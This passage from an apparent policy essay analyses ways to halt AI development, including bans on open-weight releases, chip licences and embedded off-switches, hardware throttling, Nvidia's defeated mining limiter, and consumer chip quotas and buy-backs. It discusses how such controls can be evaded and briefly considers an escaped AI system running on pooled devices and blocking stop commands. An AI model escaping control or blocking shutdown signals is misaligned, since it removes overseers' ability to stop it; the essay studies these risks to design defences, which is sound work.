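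Methods for improving existing models are a greater concern than methods for training new ones. Plan A leaves old open-weight models in circulation, so people could apply a published post-training technique to them on a single card, in hours or days. Even letting a model reason for longer can raise its performance well above what its developer advertised. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls such untapped abilities "capability overhangs" and says that researchers understand them poorly in open-weight models. MIRI's ban would slow the discovery of such techniques, but it would restrict researchers' freedom much more than Plan A would. Under Plan A, the techniques would spread, and governments would rely on their control of large-scale compute to keep the consequences manageable.

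### Objections and replies

Companies and researchers who favour open release argue that limiting it would harm those defending against AI misuse. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter on open weights, concedes that developers lose control of released models and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their argument does not depend on that interest.

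Controlled access partly answers this, since a developer can give security teams a strong model without publishing it. But the developer then chooses who qualifies, and small organisations could easily lose out. The argument from defence is also stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A defender can use a model to find and fix a software flaw before an attacker exploits it, whereas MIRI gives biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheap and defence is infeasible.

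Critics of Plan A are more concerned about power. One critic objected to the AI Futures Project that banning new open-weight models would force everyone who wanted advanced AI to use it on computers that governments can monitor. A member of the project replied that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban. If so, the ban is easier to drop, but dropping it would let new models keep reaching consumer devices throughout the slowdown.

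Another critic, Séb Krier, complained that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous directions and that the evidence behind each decision would be public. Publishing the evidence makes abuse easier to spot, but the public still wouldn't get a vote. Alexander raises the more practical problem that a government could adopt the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish algorithms, which is supposed to spread it.

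Any limit also has to work on developers abroad. Most open-weight models come from China, and Alexander expects that a Chinese ban on producing them would be effective but an American ban on companies offering them would not be very effective. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years. The cost of reaching a given capability also falls over time, so more and more countries would have to cooperate.

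A ban on publishing research raises a separate problem in countries that protect free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. It therefore remains unsettled whether the government can treat privately created information as secret from the moment it is created. MIRI says it is "not excited about" restricting research but sees no other way to stop capabilities from advancing. It hopes the restrictions will have negligible effects outside AI, but accepts that they may have to be fairly broad within the field.

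### Policy in the United States, China and the European Union

American policy in 2026 was unsettled. According to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, the chip rules of January 2026 do not ban the release of model weights, but they require chipmakers to certify that their customers will not disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government. The government also temporarily banned Claude Fable, a closed model from Anthropic, over concerns about hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return once Anthropic promised more safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model could not keep such a promise, because users can remove the safeguards. Alexander expected open models to become as capable as Fable within 6 to 12 months if trends held.

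Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (August 2026) described a debate in Washington and Silicon Valley over open-weight models, prompted by the rapid progress of Chinese ones. In it, Stanford's James Landay argued for going further and making models fully open-source, which he said would serve science and society better. Alexander reports that a few large Chinese technology companies were still spending heavily on models they gave away, while their government was becoming more sceptical.

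The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. Developers of models that pose systemic risk lose this exemption and must assess and reduce the risks and protect the models against cyberattacks, but they may still publish the weights. Because the Act's threshold for systemic risk is based on training compute, a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can fall below it, however capable the model is.

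## Chips that need a licence to keep computing

Limits on open release cannot remove the models people already have, so a halt might have to act on the hardware that runs them. A *chip licence* is a signed message that lets a chip do a set amount of work before it stops or slows. A regulator can halt licensed chips by no longer issuing licences, without knowing where the chips are. Researchers at two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed this for AI chips in January 2024, mainly to enforce export controls.

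*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into three parts: the licence, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out.

### Offline licensing

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing AI chips. It would need only an update to their *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Each licence is a small file containing:

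- the identity number of one chip
- the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that the chip may run
- a licence number, which rises with each new licence

The regulator signs the file with a private key. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone alters the file, the signature no longer matches. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it goes through these steps:

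1. It looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature, checks that the identity number is its own, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the licensed cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles from the allowance as it runs.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence. Until it has one, it does no computing.

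Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles per second would use that up in just under six days. Cycles measure how long a chip has run but not what it computed. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because the aim is only to switch chips on or off.

The chip never has to connect to a network. The owner of an isolated data centre can email a list of chip identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licences in on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes offline licensing in its plan for a "pause button" on AI development.

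Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. The chip needs firmware that only the manufacturer can sign, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and a small memory that the owner cannot easily change. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. But the licensing scheme would then depend on one piece of firmware, and a flaw in it could affect every chip that runs it. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of the firmware version as low. Petrie presents it as a stopgap until chips with stronger hardware protection arrive, which would take two to four years.

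Owners might also save licences for later, which would delay a halt. Petrie suggests that regulators could require an attestation from each chip, showing that it has used its old licences, before they issue new ones.

### Off-switches embedded in the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes one form the stronger hardware could take. Designers would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block performs some simple operation that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops performing it when its authorization runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas attacking a computer system usually requires finding only one weakness.

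Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. To raise it, the block generates a new 128-bit random number. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks and sends them, probably through the owner, to whoever authorizes its use. The authorizer signs each number and sends the signatures back. A block accepts only a signature on its own latest number, so an old licence cannot be reused.

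A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie estimates the output at about 10 kB per authorization, enough for around 600 blocks at 16 bytes per random number. Ten thousand blocks would send 160 kB. A home connection could easily handle either amount, but the operator of an isolated data centre might worry that the random numbers could be used to leak secrets.

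The blocks could work in different ways. Some could use a counter instead of random numbers, in case someone tampers with the random number generator. Others could use a different signature method, or compare part of a long stored secret without using cryptography. A single mathematical or engineering breakthrough would then disable only some of the blocks.

Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main opponent is a secret project with expert staff and a budget of around $1 billion. A more ambitious version of the goal covers a government that openly tries to unlock chips it has. Petrie does not analyse the different problem of stopping one person with one card, though the same redundancy should make a single card harder to unlock too.

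Nobody appears to have built such a chip. Petrie estimates the size of the circuits and lists possible attacks and countermeasures, but reports no prototype or simulation. The paper leaves several problems open. Leading chip designers would have to cooperate, the blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work. Other countries would also need to examine the design, the manufacturing and the keys before they trusted the switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts embedded off-switches in its "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

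The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences that unlock extra features of server processors. It is good evidence that a chip can reliably check a licence when the customer cooperates, but CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warns that companies don't typically design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

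### From data centres to homes

Both of Petrie's designs are for AI accelerators, most of which belong to large companies. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. Licensing those chips would inconvenience few people.

CNAS also recommends licences primarily for data-centre chips. It says limited mechanisms on consumer graphics cards may be useful if governments ever control their export, but it would prefer that chip companies make their consumer and data-centre designs more distinct. Such controls already exist in part, since US rules of October 2023 required permission to export certain consumer cards, as a later CNAS publication (2024) noted. Lawmakers have been more cautious, and supporters of the proposed US Chip Security Act stress that it covers data-centre chips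 and leaves gaming cards alone, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Licences could still be signed fast enough at this larger scale. If 300 million PCs each had 10,000 security blocks and renewed daily, the authorizer would have to produce 3 trillion signatures a day, or about 35 million a second. An ordinary server core can produce tens of thousands a second, so a few thousand cores would be enough. But many machines would then need access to the private keys, which would make the keys harder to guard than if they were kept in a vault.

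Failures are a bigger problem. If one in a thousand daily renewals failed, 300,000 people a day would find that their PC didn't work. A company with a data centre can assign staff to deal with failed renewals, but a household would depend on a helpline.

Both designs also suit home use poorly, because the remaining allowance disappears when the power goes off. Data-centre chips can run for months without a break, but many people switch their PCs off every night. A PC that started once a day for five years would need about 1,800 licences. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests recording used licences in spare permanent memory, of which a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits. The regulator could issue fewer, larger licences for a data centre, but that doesn't help someone who loses the unused part every evening.

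Long periods offline make this worse. The 2024 design lets an owner store several licences in advance. Under the main 2025 design, a laptop that restarts without a connection has new random numbers and no signatures for them, so it stays off. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery in an emergency. These measures would protect a data centre during a network failure but not a laptop that restarts on a boat. A chip could save its allowance in protected memory, but the memory would add cost and give attackers something else to alter.

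The owner's physical possession of the device also changes the security problem. As an intermediate step, CNAS proposes chips that show permanent evidence of tampering, which inspectors would look for on occasional visits. Governments could not inspect hundreds of millions of homes, so consumer chips would have to prevent tampering altogether. Past attempts to protect part of a processor from its owner have had mixed results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes repeated vulnerabilities in SGX, a protected area that Intel built into its processors. Many owners would also have harmless reasons to want an unlocked card, such as playing games during an outage. Any general unlocking method they found and shared would be available to dangerous users too.

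The low price of consumer devices limits how much protection a manufacturer can add. If a tamper-resistant enclosure cost $100, it would add about 0.3% to the price of a $30,000 H100 but a third to the price of a $300 phone. The security blocks themselves would add little to the price, since ten thousand of them would occupy about 2% of a phone processor with 20 billion transistors.

Stopping a consumer chip to block AI workloads also stops everything else the chip does. A phone's main processor handles emergency calls as well as AI features, and a clinic may use an ordinary PC to display scans. A manufacturer could put the security blocks only in the graphics processor, or only in the units that multiply matrices. The rest of the computer would keep working, but games and medical imaging also use those parts.

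### Stopping by default or on command

Petrie's chips stop unless they hold a valid licence. A manufacturer could instead build chips that run until they receive a signed command to stop. Owners would notice no difference before a halt, and the chips would keep running if the authorizing service failed. Petrie rejects this design because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location.

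For consumer devices, the strength of that argument depends on the type of danger. A local model needs no connection, so someone who plans to misuse one at home can avoid a stop command by keeping the computer offline. The command would still reach nearly everyone else. Devices that train a model together have to stay online, so a command could reach them. It could also reach many of the devices running copies of an escaped AI system, unless the system had enough control of them to block the message.

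Stopping by default covers offline devices, but it takes effect only when existing licences run out. If licences last 30 days and renewal dates are evenly spread, half the chips stop within 15 days and the last after 30. Shorter licences would speed up a halt but make accidental shutdowns more common. Licences that count cycles would take longer to run out on home devices, which are often switched off. If a PC could keep its unused allowance while off, Petrie's six-day sample licence would last about five weeks for someone who used the PC for four hours a day. A licence with an expiry date would avoid this delay, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not change.

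Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Such a loss would be an industrial disaster if it stopped data-centre chips, and if it stopped consumer chips it could also disable phones, shops and clinics. Chips that shut down only on command would keep running if the keys were lost, although a thief who stole the keys could still turn them off. The choice of who holds the keys therefore matters much more for consumer devices.

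A gentler default is to slow the chip down. RAND's version of offline licensing would let a graphics chip fall back to 1% of its performance, which on a high-end gaming card should be enough to display a desktop and play video. The effect on AI depends on whether the chip slows only its arithmetic or its memory too. With 1% of its arithmetic speed and its full memory bandwidth, an RTX 5090 could still generate up to about 33 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model, which is faster than people read. Its normal speed is 112. If the memory slowed to 1% as well, the card would generate about one token per second. Fine-tuning relies more on arithmetic, so slowing the arithmetic alone would make a day of fine-tuning take months.

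Governments could also have manufacturers install a licensing system and leave it unused, as CNAS suggests for data-centre chips. A consumer chip might need no licence until governments declared a halt, when an update would begin to require one. That would spare people years of renewals. But the update is a command, and a device that stays offline would never receive it.

### Licensing only AI work

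A licence that covered only dangerous AI work would avoid most of these drawbacks but would be much harder to build. Petrie thinks whole-chip licensing is probably simpler than the limits Nvidia placed on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because the chip doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

An allowance for total computing can't separate gaming from fine-tuning. Someone who plays games for four hours a day uses a graphics card heavily for 28 hours a week. The home fine-tuning run described earlier takes less than a working day on an RTX 5090, so an allowance large enough for that person would also cover the fine-tuning. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a cap on each chip does not stop people from dividing a large training run among many chips, which is how pooled training works.

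The meter could track something more specific than clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues list several possibilities, including use of the arithmetic units, which indicates matrix multiplication, and traffic between chips, which indicates that they are training or running a model together. These measurements are informative in a data centre but less so on a gaming PC, where software that sharpens images also multiplies matrices and a model that fits on one card produces no traffic between chips.

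Another approach is to train a program to recognise AI work from a combination of measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that such programs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They worked in cooperative data centres and relied partly on measurements of power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested them on people trying to avoid detection. Even if the result carried over to homes, a 5% error rate applied once to 300 million PCs would misjudge 15 million. A halt would also need to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, which can involve exactly the same arithmetic, while the program would only separate AI from other work.

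The chip would therefore need to know which model it was about to run. Petrie suggests, as future work, licences that permit only particular weights or approved workloads. At a minimum, this would require:

- a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and program, calculated from the files themselves
- a single guarded route to the processor, so that no work can start before the check
- an authority that decides which models and programs to approve

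*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) provides some evidence on the guarded route, using a prototype gate between the main processor of a small embedded board and its AI accelerator. Software normally starts a job by sending the accelerator a series of settings, such as where to find the data and how large the matrices are. The gate holds back the whole job until it has checked that a separate authority approved it and that nobody has used the approval before. In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. The check added about 10 microseconds per job.

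The prototype makes hardware approval of individual jobs look practical, but it leaves out the hardest parts of controlling consumer hardware. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes that untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the gate. An approval also specifies where the accelerator finds its data but does not guarantee the contents, so a separate system would have to check the weights.

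Approving jobs one by one would not scale to home use either. The model in the test needed 210 jobs per pass, and a language model makes one pass for every token it writes, so a home device writing 50 tokens per second would need 10,500 approvals per second. A practical licence would have to cover a whole model for days or weeks, and the device itself would have to check that each job belonged to that model.

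A more flexible option is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data and enforces rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes such a system for data centres, with open-source hardware and rules that can change as AI does. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to need several years of research. In a home, the second processor would affect people's privacy because it would monitor a personal computer.

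A licensing scheme would also need a rule for software that no authority has reviewed. Allowing it would let new dangerous models run, while blocking it would mean students and hobbyists need permission to run programs they wrote themselves. Every fine-tuned version of a model has a different fingerprint, so each would need its own approval. Phones and consoles come closest to blocking unreviewed software, since their makers already control which programs most people can install. PCs generally run whatever their owners choose. Workload licences would therefore be easiest to introduce on phones and consoles, although they matter most on gaming PCs, the home devices that can run the strongest models.

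### How long coverage would take

A licensing system built into new chips does nothing about the devices people already own. If devices last five years and owners replace a fifth of them each year, coverage is:

coverage = years of compliant sales ÷ 5

Three years of compliant sales would therefore cover 60% of the installed base, and five years would cover all of it. Companies would first have to design the chips. CNAS estimates that this would take leading firms 18 months to four years for data-centre chips. If consumer chips took as long, coverage would reach 60% between four and a half and seven years after governments decided to act.

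It is generous to assume that people replace the same number of old devices each year, because some people keep devices much longer than others. The last column of the table instead assumes that people replace a fifth of the *remaining* old devices each year. The middle column keeps the same number of replacements each year but assumes that a tenth of new devices come from manufacturers that don't comply.

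| Years of compliant sales | Even replacement | Even replacement, 10% of sales non-compliant | A fifth of remaining old devices replaced each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 90% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 89% |

Under the last column's assumptions, coverage would take over 13 years to reach 95% and over 20 to reach 99%, plus design time. Pooled training becomes difficult at around those levels, and preventing individual misuse requires even higher coverage. The policy could slow replacement further by making cards that need no licence more valuable. People might stock up on these cards before the rules took effect and repair old ones instead of discarding them.

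Data centres have the same problem in a milder form. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that deployment would take four years after development to become widespread enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also expects a substantial transition during which older data-centre chips remain outside any hardware rules. But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate chips less than a year old make up two-thirds of the total. Consumer computing capacity grows far more slowly, so old devices would keep a large share of it for years.

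A firmware update could shorten the wait if existing consumer devices had the necessary security features. Petrie suggests persuading companies to install it by making it a condition of their warranty or of future chip purchases. But the owner of a used graphics card has no warranty to lose and may never buy another card from the manufacturer. Many devices install updates automatically, so an update could still reach many ordinary users, but people who wanted to keep a card that works without a licence could refuse it.

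Meanwhile, dangerous work would require less and less hardware. Covering 60% of devices would take four and a half to seven years. Over that period, at the 3-fold yearly rate given earlier, the compute needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 140 to 2,200. Chip licences for consumer hardware would therefore have to start long before a halt, and would still depend on research restrictions to keep older devices from becoming more dangerous in the meantime.

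## Consumer chips limited by design or by quota

A licensing system needs an authority to keep issuing or withholding licences for as long as people own the chips. Governments could avoid this by having manufacturers sell consumer chips that are permanently bad at dangerous work, or by limiting how many capable chips they sell. Neither approach requires contact with a device after the sale. But the limits have to be in place years before a halt, so a government can't use them to act suddenly.

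### Memory size and bandwidth

By Epoch AI's formula, a card with 12 GB of memory can hold a 4-bit model of about 6 billion parameters, compared with about 40 billion for an RTX 5090. But heavier compression can make larger models fit, as Bartlett's test of a 27-billion-parameter model showed, and mixture-of-experts models can run from a PC's ordinary memory. A rule would therefore have to limit the memory of the whole computer, which would inconvenience film editors and scientists. It would also affect gamers, since some recent games use more than 8 GB of the card's memory at high settings.

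Cutting memory bandwidth slows a model down without stopping it. At an eighth of its normal bandwidth, an RTX 5090 could generate at most 14 tokens per second with a 16 GB model, down from 112. A 20,000-token answer would take 24 minutes, which is tolerable for someone planning an attack. A mixture-of-experts model that reads 1.5 GB per token could still reach about 150 tokens per second. Gamers would notice the cut much more, because it would leave the RTX 5090 with about as much bandwidth as a mid-range graphics card from 2016.

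Smaller cuts achieve very little. Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2, made for the Chinese market, has a quarter less memory and bandwidth than the RTX 5090. It can still hold Qwen 3.8 27B in memory and run it at up to 79 tokens per second. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist who says that many developers used the card for AI training and inference. Chinese customs began blocking imports of the card in May 2026.

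### Matrix units and links between cards

Modern graphics chips contain *matrix units*, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. Training depends on them, but generating text makes little use of them. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialised chips for the two stages of inference, found that large matrix units add very little speed when a model is writing its answer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that memory is the main constraint, both on phones and in data centres. An RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model for one user could run at one-thirtieth of its arithmetic speed without slowing text generation.

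That gap might let a chip designer block training while leaving harmless local models alone, but the designer would have to slow more than the matrix units. If every PC trained thirty times more slowly, a frontier run that now needs 15 million PCs would need 450 million, more than the world's total of suitable machines. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090's ordinary cores, which draw the graphics, at about 105 trillion operations per second, half the speed of the matrix units in the format used here. Removing the matrix units would only halve the card's rated training speed, though the practical loss might be larger. Any deeper cut would have to slow the cores that games run on.

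A limit on arithmetic speed does not restrict a chip's memory or bandwidth. Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China, has about 15% of an H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed but more memory and higher bandwidth, so it can generate text for a single user slightly faster. Developers can also make up for slow chips by using more of them, and Tencent has trained a large model on H20s. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best designs that American export rules permit. Compared with an existing restricted chip, their designs processed prompts only 4% faster but generated text 27% faster.

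Slower links between chips mainly affect training on many chips at once. The 2022 export rules limited processing power in combination with link speed, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how companies kept their chips just under the thresholds. According to a January 2024 magazine article, *Nvidia swerves Chinese sanctions*, Nvidia cut the link speed of its chips for China from 600 to 400 GB per second, which left them with about 70% of their original performance. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips with reduced link speed.

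Limits on links between chips would do even less to control home devices. Recent gaming cards have no dedicated links to one another, and pooled training already works over internet connections thousands of times slower than the connections inside a PC. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* suggests that each AI chip could be limited to connecting with chips on an approved list. But a gaming card exchanges data with other homes through the PC's processor and network adapter, so a list stored in the card would not show where the data went.

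### Measured slowdowns

Designers can also limit lesser-known parts of a chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running typical calculations from large language models. They cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level, or made a delay eight times as long. The table lists how much performance the chip lost while processing a prompt and while generating an answer. The *cache* is fast memory that all the chip's cores share, and *core memory* is the smaller, faster memory inside each group of cores.

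| Change | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size cut to an eighth | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay eight times as long | 3% | 80% |
| Cache output rate cut to an eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Core memory bandwidth cut to an eighth | 63% | 17% |
| Main memory bandwidth cut to an eighth | 34% | 51% |

Only the cut in main memory bandwidth noticeably slows both prompt processing and text generation, and its effect on each is moderate. A long cache delay hardly affects prompt processing, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and the cores can do other work while they wait. Text generation leaves less other work to do, so the cores sit idle. Training also processes many tokens together, so it should respond more like prompt processing, but Ma and colleagues did not test it.

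A chip would therefore need at least two limits to slow both training and inference. Combining limits usually slows a chip less than multiplying their separate effects would suggest, because a second limit adds less delay when the first is already the bottleneck. There were exceptions. For example, a smaller cache combined with slower main memory slowed prompt reading by more than their separate effects implied.

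Ma and colleagues also ran six other programs, including scientific and graphics software. Cutting the cache and core memory slowed most of them far less than it slowed the language model, although it also hurt one scientific simulation that relies on core memory. Switching off some of the cores slowed nearly everything. These results are the best evidence that a chip can be designed to slow AI more than other work. Each limit would need only about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits. But the six programs were short samples and none was a game. Ray tracing, which many games use for realistic light, depends heavily on the cache.

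The results may not carry over exactly to a home PC either. In the simulated writing stage, the chip served 128 requests at once. A home user usually makes one request at a time, which should make main memory bandwidth matter more.

Even the largest loss in the table, 80%, makes the work take five times as long. An RTX 5090 with that loss could still generate about 22 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model, and a fine-tuning run that now takes a working day would take a working week. A frontier training run on pooled PCs would need five times as many machines, which would be a substantial obstacle at first. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model threefold each year, they would cancel a fivefold slowdown in about a year and a half.

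Ma and colleagues designed these limits to switch on when someone detects dangerous behaviour, but a manufacturer could set them permanently at the factory. They argue that software could not get around the limits, because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware available. The user could still switch to a smaller model, which Ma and colleagues count as a success because it reduces the AI's capability. But switching prevents misuse only if the smaller model is harmless.

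### Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter

A manufacturer can try to make a chip recognise one kind of work and slow only that, instead of slowing the whole chip. Nvidia did this on a large scale in 2021, when gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because other people wanted them for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earn money by using computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the *hash rate* is the number of guesses per second.

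On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that its forthcoming RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its hash rate by about half, but would run games at full speed. Nvidia announced a separate range of cards for miners the same day. It said the limiter relied on a secure check between the chip, its firmware and the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the card.

The limiter first failed in March 2021, when Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally included internal code that removed the limit on some RTX 3060s. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. In May, the company extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, under the name Lite Hash Rate. Cards already sold kept their full speed.

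During 2021, mining programs recovered part of the lost speed. In May 2022, less than fifteen months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, publicly available software restored all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose. It is difficult to say how much the limiter helped gamers, because cryptocurrency prices and the supply of cards changed over the same period.

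The episode shows that a manufacturer can limit one kind of work on ordinary gaming cards and sell them in large numbers without harming their performance in games. It also shows that such a limit is fragile when software can lift it. One faulty software release removed the limit on some cards, and once someone had written a program to defeat it, other owners only had to download it. A limit built into the circuits, with no software control, would avoid both problems, but the manufacturer could not correct it if it turned out to slow a medical program.

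AI would be harder to limit than mining in three respects:

- Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation that the card could learn to recognise. AI programs vary and change constantly, and much of their arithmetic also occurs in games.
- Halving the speed of mining halves the income from a card, which can make the electricity not worth paying for. Halving the speed of a language model only means waiting twice as long for an answer that might be worth a great deal to the user.
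- Nvidia had a commercial reason to limit mining, since it wanted to keep gamers as customers and could sell miners other cards. In 2026, many people buy its gaming cards partly to run AI, so it would probably limit them only if the law required it.

Removing Nvidia's limiter was a matter between the company and its customers, whereas during a halt a government could prosecute people who distributed software for removing an AI limit. That would deter companies and most hobbyists, but probably not someone already planning a serious crime.

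### Games that run on neural networks

Since 2018, Nvidia's gaming cards have used their matrix units to run DLSS, software that draws a game at low resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the missing detail. In 2025, Nvidia rebuilt DLSS around a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. A card designed to run transformers poorly would now also be worse at displaying games. A card without matrix units would have to draw every pixel in the ordinary way, at a much lower frame rate in demanding games.

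Designers could look for differences between how games and AI training use a chip. DLSS does its arithmetic in bursts of at most a few milliseconds per frame, whereas training does the same arithmetic for days. A chip could slow down after several hours of continuous heavy use, but this would also affect people who render films overnight. Games can also manage with low-precision numbers, so a consumer chip might do fast matrix arithmetic only at 8 bits or fewer. That would once have ruled out most training, but DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic.

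Manufacturers could also restrict the matrix units to neural networks they approve, such as DLSS. Independent developers would then need permission to use the units, and the ordinary cores could still do half as much arithmetic as before. A manufacturer could make a consumer chip much slower at training, but a chip flexible enough to run new games will probably always be able to do some training.

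Ning and Wentzlaff are more optimistic about limiting AI performance in general. They argue that governments could write rules that lead to gaming chips "inherently limited in AI performance". Adding architectural features to a rule made it much better at predicting how fast a chip would run AI. Among chips that met such a rule, the spread in performance was up to 42 times narrower than under a limit on theoretical speed alone. This would help a regulator who wanted to slow inference without banning every fast graphics card. But the study assessed designs by how well they run language models, so it provides no direct evidence that a gaming chip could be made unable to train them.

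### Plan A's quota and redesign

Under Plan A, governments would leave consumer devices alone at first. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would act only if consumer hardware seemed on track to reach about twice its current level. They would then introduce cap and trade, redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI, or do both. At current growth rates, consumer hardware would reach that level in the mid-2030s, but an economic boom caused by advanced AI could make it happen sooner.

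Under cap and trade, governments would decide how much capable hardware manufacturers could sell each year and issue permits for that amount. A manufacturer would need permits for each capable chip and could buy them from competitors. If buyers wanted more chips than the cap allowed, the price of permits would rise until enough buyers dropped out. In the combined version, manufacturers could sell as many redesigned chips as they liked without permits. They would then have a strong reason to redesign the chips in office laptops and phones and keep their permits for customers who would pay extra.

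The result depends on what the permits measure. If they measured arithmetic speed, a manufacturer could use few permits to sell chips like the H20, which have slow arithmetic but plenty of fast memory and are excellent at running models. A cap on memory would reduce inference more but affect more ordinary uses. Plan A focuses here on training, for which arithmetic speed is the more sensible measure.

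Scott Alexander says people would not need a licence for a phone or laptop and would at most pay a tax until redesigned chips were ready. He also says the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a 43% tax would offset only one year's decline, so a lasting cap would need a tax that kept rising.

A bigger problem is that the trigger measures only hardware. Doubling the amount of consumer hardware halves the share a secret project needs, from 5–10% to 2.5–5%. Better algorithms have the same effect in less than eight months if they improve threefold a year, or in about twenty months if they improve 1.5-fold a year. Consumer hardware could therefore become dangerous long before the amount of it doubled. A better trigger would be the estimated share of devices needed for a frontier run, which would reflect both trends.

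Plan A deals with this partly by slowing algorithmic progress and partly by being temporary. As Astral Codex Ten explains, its designers accept that dangerous training may eventually need only the hardware found in a university. They think stopping this trend completely could require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth, so they aim to finish the difficult work on AI safety within a decade or two. A quota on consumer chips would only have to delay the problem until then.

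The redesign would also take time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips that run models efficiently but are bad at training them would take one to four years. It rates the idea's feasibility as medium and warns that people could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training easily. Chips that can do operations only in a fixed order may be harder to repurpose. Such a design might suit the part of a phone that handles voice typing, but not a graphics card, which has to run whatever code a game's developer writes.

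Even a perfect redesign that kept consumer chips from training models would still allow inference. Someone could run a dangerous model on such a chip, and pooled devices could answer requests or run copies of an escaped AI system. Plan A relies on its ban on new open-weight models to limit that danger.

### Sales limits, buy-backs and a halt to production

Cap and trade is one of several ways to reduce the number of capable devices. Governments could also ban only the sale of cards with more than 16 GB of memory. This would affect few households, since most PCs have smaller cards or none. The largest 4-bit model that a new gaming card could run would then have about 12 billion parameters by Epoch AI's formula. American export rules already treat consumer products separately, and CSET describes a licence exception for chips not meant for data centres. A domestic sales limit could similarly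 apply a strict rule to the top cards and a lighter one to the rest.

A *buy-back* is the only one of these measures that removes devices people already own. The government would pay owners to hand in capable cards, perhaps well above the market price. Buying ten million cards at $2,000 each would cost $20 billion. People with no special need for a card would be the most willing to sell, while someone who planned to misuse one would keep it. A high price would also encourage people to buy new cards to resell to the government, unless sales of new cards were already limited.

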